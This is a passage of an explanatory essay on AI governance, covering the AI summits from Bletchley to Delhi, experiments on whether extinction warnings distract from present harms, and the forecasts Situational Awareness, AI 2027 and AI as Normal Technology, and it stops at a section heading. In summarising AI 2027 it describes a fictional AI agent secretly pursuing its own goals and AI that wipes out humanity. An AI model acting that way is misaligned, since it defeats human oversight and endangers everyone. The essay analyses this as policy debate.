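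The United States took on both agendas at once. Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also directed federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in housing and public benefits, protect workers and consumers, and strengthen privacy. The order was so broad that Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) could easily summarize it in one line as an order with privacy standards. At Bletchley, the American government also announced a safety institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024.

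The order is the best evidence from 2023 that attention to frontier models need not reduce attention to present harms. But officials might have done more about discrimination if they had not also been working on frontier models.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Each later host moved the summits further from Bletchley's agenda, beginning with a change of name.

| Summit | Frontier oversight | Present harms and wider effects |
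|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Testing by governments; Bengio's scientific report | One paragraph of the Declaration; one of four roundtables on risk |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks | "Inclusivity" joined safety and innovation as a theme |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Deadline for the frameworks promised in Seoul | Work, the environment and AI in the public interest |
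| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | One of seven working groups, on safe and trusted AI | Working groups on skills, inclusion and social good |

Work on present harms gained money and time on the agenda in Paris, where talk of extinction had become less common, as would be expected if such talk had been holding that work back. Governments and foundations backed Current AI, a new partnership for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. About 60 countries signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI.

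But the United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. As the summit closed, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which ended both its instructions on discrimination and its reporting rules for frontier models.

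Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee in the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that others were dealing with those issues. Officials had given a similar reason for narrowing the Bletchley summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to address them. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had suggested when the government announced the new name that little was changing, because the institute's focus "from the start has been on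 security". That is hard to reconcile with a founding document that made societal impacts one of four priorities.

After its name changed, the AI Security Institute gave up its focus on bias but continued its research on loss of control, even though ministers had largely stopped talking about extinction. In February 2026 it announced that an AI alignment project it runs had raised a total of £27 million and would fund 60 research projects.

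Other political pressures make Paris hard to use as a test of the distraction claim. Trump had just returned to power, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Western governments weeks earlier, and Britain had a new government that badly wanted economic growth. Those pressures would have worked against new rules on discrimination whatever anyone said about superintelligence. They suggest that in 2025 other concerns, chiefly investment and national security, drew governments' attention away from present harms more than the fear of extinction did.

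## Experiments and attention data on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Comparing the Bletchley and Paris summits can't isolate how extinction warnings affected concern about present harms, because too much else changed between them. An experiment can isolate the effect by showing the warnings to only some people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three such experiments with a total of 10,800 participants.

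### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and divided them into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

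In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various existential and immediate harms. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it occurred. In June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

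The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some effects will look real by chance, so the adjusted P-values, which account for this, are the better guide.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
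|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
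| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. Only one result supports the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 points in May that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in June, though June was not an exact repeat because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American. A calculation from the published P-values suggests that, in the June experiment, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales is unlikely for any of the three ratings.

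Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, even when they had just read about extinction. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally.

### What the ratings leave open

In the February experiment, the extinction headlines raised the ratings for both kinds of harm. Participants could rate every concern highly, whereas governments and legislatures have to divide limited money and time among them. Participants also read five headlines once, which may have little in common with years of news coverage. Members of the public don't decide which experts a committee hears or which research a ministry funds.

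In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also takes the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

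The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said when the article appeared that he had been wrong about individual opinion and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also didn't think the warnings had hurt the coalitions that lobby on present harms. Since Biden's executive order, he had seen many cases in which those coalitions and the ones worried about catastrophe had benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

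### Making people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI, so participants couldn't rate everything highly. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, and the team used the answers to rank the themes by how well they might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

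Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst of the six themes for most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The campaigners who ran this test came from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and wanted a better way to win support for rules on AI, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction look unimportant. But three messages are a small sample of what people might say about a theme. A single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better line about extinction might have raised the average for extinction.

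Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. If extinction warnings interest the public so little, they are unlikely to take much public attention from other issues. They can still influence political leaders, and the extinction statement helped to persuade Sunak when he was prime minister.

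Given the test's results, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people worried about catastrophe campaign on jobs and children instead. That would bring more attention to present harms, an effect the distraction claim doesn't anticipate. However, all of this evidence predates the 2026 calls to slow AI development, and people may now find catastrophe easier to imagine.

### Share and amount

Data on what newspapers, parliaments and funders did can show effects that a survey can't, but they are easy to misread because a topic's share of attention can fall while the amount of attention it gets rises. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about the dangers of AI in one year, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. The next year it runs 300, with 180 on present harms and 120 on extinction. The share given to present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number of articles on them has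 risen from 80 to 180.

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms means that those harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings. A drop in their share of attention doesn't establish this if total attention has grown. An increase in attention to present harms doesn't refute it either. Suppose a newspaper's coverage of present harms more than doubles to 180 articles, but would have reached 200 without the extinction stories. Those stories displaced 20 articles. Researchers can't observe how many articles would have run, so they have to estimate the number or look for signs of displacement. A falling share is good evidence by itself only when the total is fixed, as at a two-day summit, where time spent on one subject is unavailable for others.

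### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about extinction, looked in late 2023 for signs that extinction warnings were drawing attention away from present harms. He considered each of his measures weak on its own, but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that this was happening.

He collected Google search data on 14 topics, people and organisations, most of them connected with present harms. Search interest in 11 of them was higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings. Because interest in AI was growing generally, he also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI as a whole. The model measures both in standard deviations, which are based on how much each series usually varies.

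According to the model, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction lowered interest in copyright by 0.3 and in "AI ethics" by 0.1. It raised interest in Emily Bender by 0.4 and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. For the other ten, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which he conceded is probably false. Copyright is also a poor test, because most people who search for it may not have AI in mind.

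Critics of extinction talk also gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time, possibly because they disagreed with a famous warning.

Grants bear more directly on the distraction claim. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower decline, because foundations often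 take months to approve a grant and may have begun work on these before the warnings.

As policy evidence against crowding out, Grunewald cited Biden's executive order and bipartisan bills in Congress on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. The order is stronger evidence than the bills, because introducing a bill takes little effort. He accepted that the Bletchley agenda was some evidence for crowding out, but thought an international summit had good reason to concentrate on inherently global risks.

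*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. It adds that in 2024, after more than a year of public debate about extinction, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems. The analysis cites Grunewald for part of its evidence, so the two are not independent findings.

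### News coverage

Journalists wrote far more about present harms than about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that described a negative impact of AI, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and threats to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. An article could count in several categories. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks in 9.1% of these articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

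The study has serious limits. Because of paywalls and dead links, the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the impacts, and when they checked it against 1,060 impacts that people had labelled, it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. These errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap between societal and existential risks.

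Results also depend on how researchers define the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted coverage from six countries using a different scheme, which puts extinction in the same category as ordinary failures and limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 20% of American articles, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental risks. Quoting the 20% as coverage of extinction would badly overstate that coverage.

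Neither study tracks coverage from year to year, so neither can show displacement. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news before and after ChatGPT's launch. It found much more warning language afterwards, and more references to unspecified "AI risks". Such vague warnings might make it harder for readers to learn about particular harms. However, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish opinion pieces emphasized short-term risks more after the launch, while long-term risks hardly appeared.

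### Parliaments and official documents

In the years after extinction warnings reached governments, politicians talked more about AI, and a growing share of what they said was about work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 19 speeches on AI and work per 10,000 in 2023, and about 57 in early 2026.

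This is less encouraging than it appears for people who want protection from present harms, because speeches about work include those that welcome AI. When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to promote AI or invest in it, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% were to provide training, and only 2.3% were to compensate workers. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity, and the radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted restrictions. If something was drawing parliaments away from protecting workers, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause than fear of extinction. However, Chueri and Törnberg did not measure talk of extinction, discrimination or privacy, so work could have drawn attention away from those subjects.

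The evidence from US federal documents is mixed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 documents from 2020 to January 2026 and found that they addressed security, robustness and governance more often than most socioeconomic risks. This is consistent with the critics' claim that extinction warnings crowd out present harms, but a rule about securing AI against hackers may have nothing to do with superintelligence. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

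State legislators seem to have ignored the most speculative risks. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state committees on AI with research papers from human-computer interaction and related fields. The risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the papers and in none of the committee reports. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the papers and 44% of the reports. Extinction warnings are very unlikely to have crowded present harms out of reports that didn't discuss the danger, though they could have influenced the legislators' other work.

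### Research papers

The clearest case of a falling share is in research, and the evidence comes from critics of AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and neglects racism against Black people. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. The last two rows of the table are derived from their counts.

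| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics as a share of the two fields together | 90% | 49% |
| Ethics as a share of all accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Ethics' share of the combined ethics and safety papers fell by almost half. However, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so ethics' share of AI research as a whole rose slightly. Papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69 but remained a small part of ethics research. At the main technical conferences, ethics' share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. These conferences accept a limited number of papers, so it is more plausible that safety papers displaced ethics papers there, but they could equally have displaced papers on other subjects.

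Most of the safety papers covered topics other than extinction, with 72% on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Safety research grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after the extinction statement, but also just after ChatGPT had given researchers a new kind of system to study. Silva and Oduro's complaint about what safety research leaves out has better support, since only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

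*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate fields, with 83.1% homophily, a measure of how far members of a network keep to their own group. Safety therefore did not obviously grow by recruiting from ethics. The two fields can still compete for the same grants, and paper counts don't measure which field gets them.

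A related dispute is over whether debate about robot rights distracts from biased algorithms. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) found 9,694 publications on robot rights and moral status and 8,769 on reducing bias. The work on bias had nearly three times as many grants (4,467 against 1,591) and more than six times as many policy documents (902 against 136). A speculative subject can evidently produce many papers without attracting much funding or official attention. A similar count of grants for extinction research would test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms more directly than a count of papers does.

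## Three forecasts and the policies they recommend

Three widely read forecasts recommend different government policies. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) both describe an intelligence explosion within a few years. But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win a race to superintelligence, whereas Kokotajlo's team wants it to agree on a slowdown with China. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect no explosion and think drastic measures against one could do serious harm.

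### Aschenbrenner's route to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier warned OpenAI about gaps in its security, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. In June he published 165 pages of essays on the future of AI, which he dedicated to Sutskever.

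He begins his chapter on the intelligence explosion, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and he too ends the quotation just before the proviso about docility. His own argument has more numbers in it than Good's:

1. If recent trends continue, AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027.
2. Developers will by then have tens of millions of chips, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more.
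3. The automated researchers need no fundamentally new idea. They only have to speed up the existing improvement in algorithms, which he puts at roughly threefold a year.
4. If they do a decade's work in a year, algorithms become about 100,000 times more efficient. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from systems that already match expert researchers.
5. The resulting superintelligence solves robotics, speeds up other sciences and gives whoever controls it a decisive military advantage.

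Aschenbrenner assumed that a million times as much research would make progress only ten times faster, because experiments need scarce chips. He also thought that difficulty automating the last tenth of a researcher's job might delay full automation by a couple of years. In that case, partial automation would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

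He answered the objection that ideas get harder to find by estimating that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while a leading company's research staff had grown about tenfold. In Forethought's growth model, those figures correspond to an r of about 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware.

Aschenbrenner found an objection from his friend James Bradbury more compelling. Bradbury argued that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier models because they lack computing power. Automated researchers would have to share computing power too, so adding them might not speed up progress as much as Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had not been working on language models and did not know the companies' unpublished methods. Both explanations fit the facts, so the academics' example doesn't settle how much computing power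 would limit an intelligence explosion.

### Security, a national project and a lead

Aschenbrenner bases his policies on the fear that a spy could copy the first automated researcher, since a finished AI model is just a large file of numbers, and so let China start its own intelligence explosion. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he calls for data centres with no outside connections that are guarded like military bases, strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and approval from several people before anyone runs code.

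He thought AI companies would not do enough of this voluntarily. A company that accepted a 10% slowdown for security would lose ground to its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. This is a demand for strict frontier oversight. It follows directly from his belief in an intelligence explosion, because a stolen system that can build its own successors is worth far more than a stolen chatbot.

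His belief in an intelligence explosion made him much less interested in other kinds of oversight. In *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a partnership like the Defense Department's with Boeing. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also called it the only sane option, because he thought no chief executive should command such a weapon. He thought people who proposed licences and safety standards were making "a category error". Regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but during an explosion the situation would change every week, leaving officials no time for evaluations that took years. He regarded almost all the politics of AI governance as "a sideshow", apart from preparing for the project.

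That is an unusually open case of crowding out. It takes attention away from work on present harms, from the licensing that Altman had proposed to the Senate a year earlier, and from the testing of models that governments had begun after Bletchley.

Aschenbrenner also made the full case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thought China would accept a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

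This plan could create the close race it is supposed to prevent, a problem he only partly addresses. He wrote that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make an extreme effort to steal it, but an American crash programme costing trillions of dollars would probably change their minds. He expected rapid progress to alert them even without the programme. If he was right about that, starting early would do little harm.

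Some American officials wanted something similar. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The commissioners may not have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, since Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk nine years earlier. In a publication with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argues that democracies must stay ahead and that their main task is not to squander the advantage they have.

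In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essays in May 2026 and found that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep. Some of his deadlines are still a year or more away.

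### The fund

Aschenbrenner recalls in *The Project* that in early 2020, when few Americans took the coming pandemic seriously, all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". He responded similarly to his AI forecast. Axios (2024) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when the essays came out. His announcement of the essays opened in the language of investing: "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI."

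The firm's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in makers of chips and memory, cloud providers and power companies. It also took private stakes, including one in Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* Early backers included the trading firm Jane Street and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* repeats a Wall Street Journal estimate that the fund grew from a few hundred million dollars to about $20 billion in under two years. CNBC put the fund's peak at $45 billion, possibly because it counted assets bought with borrowed money.

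Aschenbrenner reported that his AI fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. Days later AI shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and on 30 July it sold nearly all its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund had returned to the market with a $400 million bet by 6 August. Aschenbrenner is now considering trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

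The crash is poor evidence against his forecast. The Decoder points out that the build-out he predicted is happening, and that debt forced him to sell just before some of the shares recovered. His earlier gains are equally poor evidence for an explosion, because companies can spend heavily on chips without AI improving itself. The fund gives him a financial interest in the industrial mobilisation he expects, and a share in one of the companies that his national project would absorb. But the security he asks for would be expensive for those companies, so not all of his policies serve his investments.

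### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modeled such a race a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

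A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is therefore how much more a team values its own success than a rival's. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how skilled anyone is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of its rival is worth 0.8 to the team, the probability that its AI works, so it gains 0.008. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep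 cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

The general result is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1, it gives:

| Number of teams | Prize for coming first (e) | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. The danger falls if skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams and e at 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 is enough for both to choose full safety. The danger also falls if teams merge or come to trust each other. If AI gives the winner no decisive lead, teams lose little by coming second, so e is small and they have little reason to take risks. In this model, then, the belief that the winner will gain a decisive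 lead adds to the danger, whether or not the belief is true.

Aschenbrenner's claim about leads holds when the teams know each other's skill. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team, divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. This also supports his concern about theft, which would shrink the lead. But the overall risk is higher than when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because many races are close.

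In the model, his national project would have mixed effects. With µ at 1 and e at 0.5, five American companies and one Chinese company that do not know each other's skill each choose a safety level of about 0.33. If the American companies merge, the two remaining teams both choose full safety. But if the campaign for the merger convinces both countries that losing would be as bad as a disaster, e rises to 1 and safety drops to 0.5, which is still higher than before the merger but loses most of the gain.

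The model is greatly simplified. Every team dislikes all its rivals equally, chooses its safety level only once, and understands the danger. A company that thought a disaster unlikely would take more risks than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the teams have no enforceable agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest such an agreement as a way out.

### AI 2027 and the plan that followed it

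Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors want such an agreement. The co-authors include Thomas Larsen, who once worked at MIRI, and Scott Alexander, who in a 2015 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, criticised OpenAI's plan to share its technology. They published their scenario in April 2025.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of increasingly capable AI agents. China steals one of them, and the two countries race. By mid-2027, OpenBrain has automated most of its research and is making progress ten times faster. The automated research produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals, and has to decide whether to keep using it.

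The story has two endings. In "Race", OpenBrain continues because it fears China, and superintelligent AI eventually wipes out humanity. In "Slowdown", it pauses to build systems it can trust and keeps control of them, but a small group ends up with enormous and lasting power. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written by an admirer of the scenario, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

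Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner agree on most of what would happen: AI automates research, progress speeds up tenfold, and China tries to steal the results. They draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about control and treaties. Aschenbrenner thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence can be solved if the leader has enough time, and he doesn't believe a treaty would hold. Kokotajlo's team thinks the race itself is the most likely route to catastrophe, so they consider a treaty worth a great deal of effort.

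Their sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what they want to happen instead. In the scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. Even so, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly.

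The plan depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating in time. Aschenbrenner thought breaking a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Since an explosion might need no new chips, inspectors would have to know what companies were running in their existing data centres. They might have time to detect cheating if an explosion took a year or more, but probably not if it took a few weeks.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, has read *AI 2027*. This is weaker evidence of influence than Sunak's speech before Bletchley, because a politician who reads about a disastrous AI race may conclude that his country should try to win it.

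### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI normal because they think people can stay in control of it and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a sudden takeoff by separating several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations gradually change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in what the best models can do does not produce an equal jump in their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They offer their forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

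Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a few companies that are eager to use their own tools. Aschenbrenner says that people might still be getting haircuts as usual while AI research takes off. His argument fails only if AI research has its own bottlenecks, and slow adoption by customers is not evidence that it does. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. It also denies that people could keep advanced AI under control without first aligning its goals with theirs.

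Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They prefer this to restricting who may build or hold powerful models. Restrictions are hard to enforce once many people know how to build the technology. While restrictions last, they leave the technology with a few companies. Those companies gain power, and a flaw in one of their models can affect everyone who depends on it.

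They would put more defences outside the model, for example against fraudulent email. A model asked to write a persuasive message often can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. An email filter has a better chance because it can check the sender, the link and thousands of similar messages. It also works against fraudsters who use another model, or none. Much of this work would also reduce present harms, so in this case disbelief in an intelligence explosion leads to more attention to them.

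Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with inequality among the likely results. Someone who expects an explosion can accept this and still worry about the opposite mistake, which is to rely on resilience alone when an explosion is coming. Better filters, safer hospitals and stronger public institutions take years to build, while Aschenbrenner expects the explosion to take one year. Resilience makes sense under either forecast, but it's enough only if change is slow.

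### What both sides support

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen: Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they agreed on despite their forecasts. They accepted that AI might still fail at routine tasks in 2029, that its economic effects would be at least comparable to those of the internet, and that alignment was still an unsolved problem. Kapoor and colleagues supported these measures:

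- keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own
- require developers to be transparent
- have independent auditors check developers
- build governments' capacity to track the development of AI
- prevent recursive self-improvement that nobody monitors
- help the economy benefit from the spread of AI

Each side has its own reasons for supporting the same measures. Kokotajlo's team needs transparency to see an explosion coming, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it because reducing uncertainty is one of their main goals. Not giving AI sole control of critical systems would prevent both accidents with today's unreliable models and takeovers by future ones. This agreement doesn't come from a compromise between the forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a guide to *AI as Normal Technology* why such a compromise is hard to find.

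In the race model, teams take more risks overall when they know how skilled their rivals are, so a company that publishes every advance in automated research might make its competitors hurry. Confidential reports to auditors and governments would avoid some of that, and could help countries check compliance with a treaty. The shared measures also don't settle how fast AI should be allowed to improve itself while it is being monitored. Kokotajlo's team wants governments to prevent a runaway explosion even if they could see every step of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect governments to face that decision.

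## Investors and the fight over AI laws, 2023 to 2026

People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming can agree that AI developers should be transparent and have independent auditors. American legislators who tried to write such measures into law nevertheless met well-funded opposition from investors and AI companies. Some of these opponents said they didn't believe in an intelligence explosion, but Marc Andreessen, the investor who became the best known of them, welcomed the prospect of something like one.

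### Welcoming the takeoff

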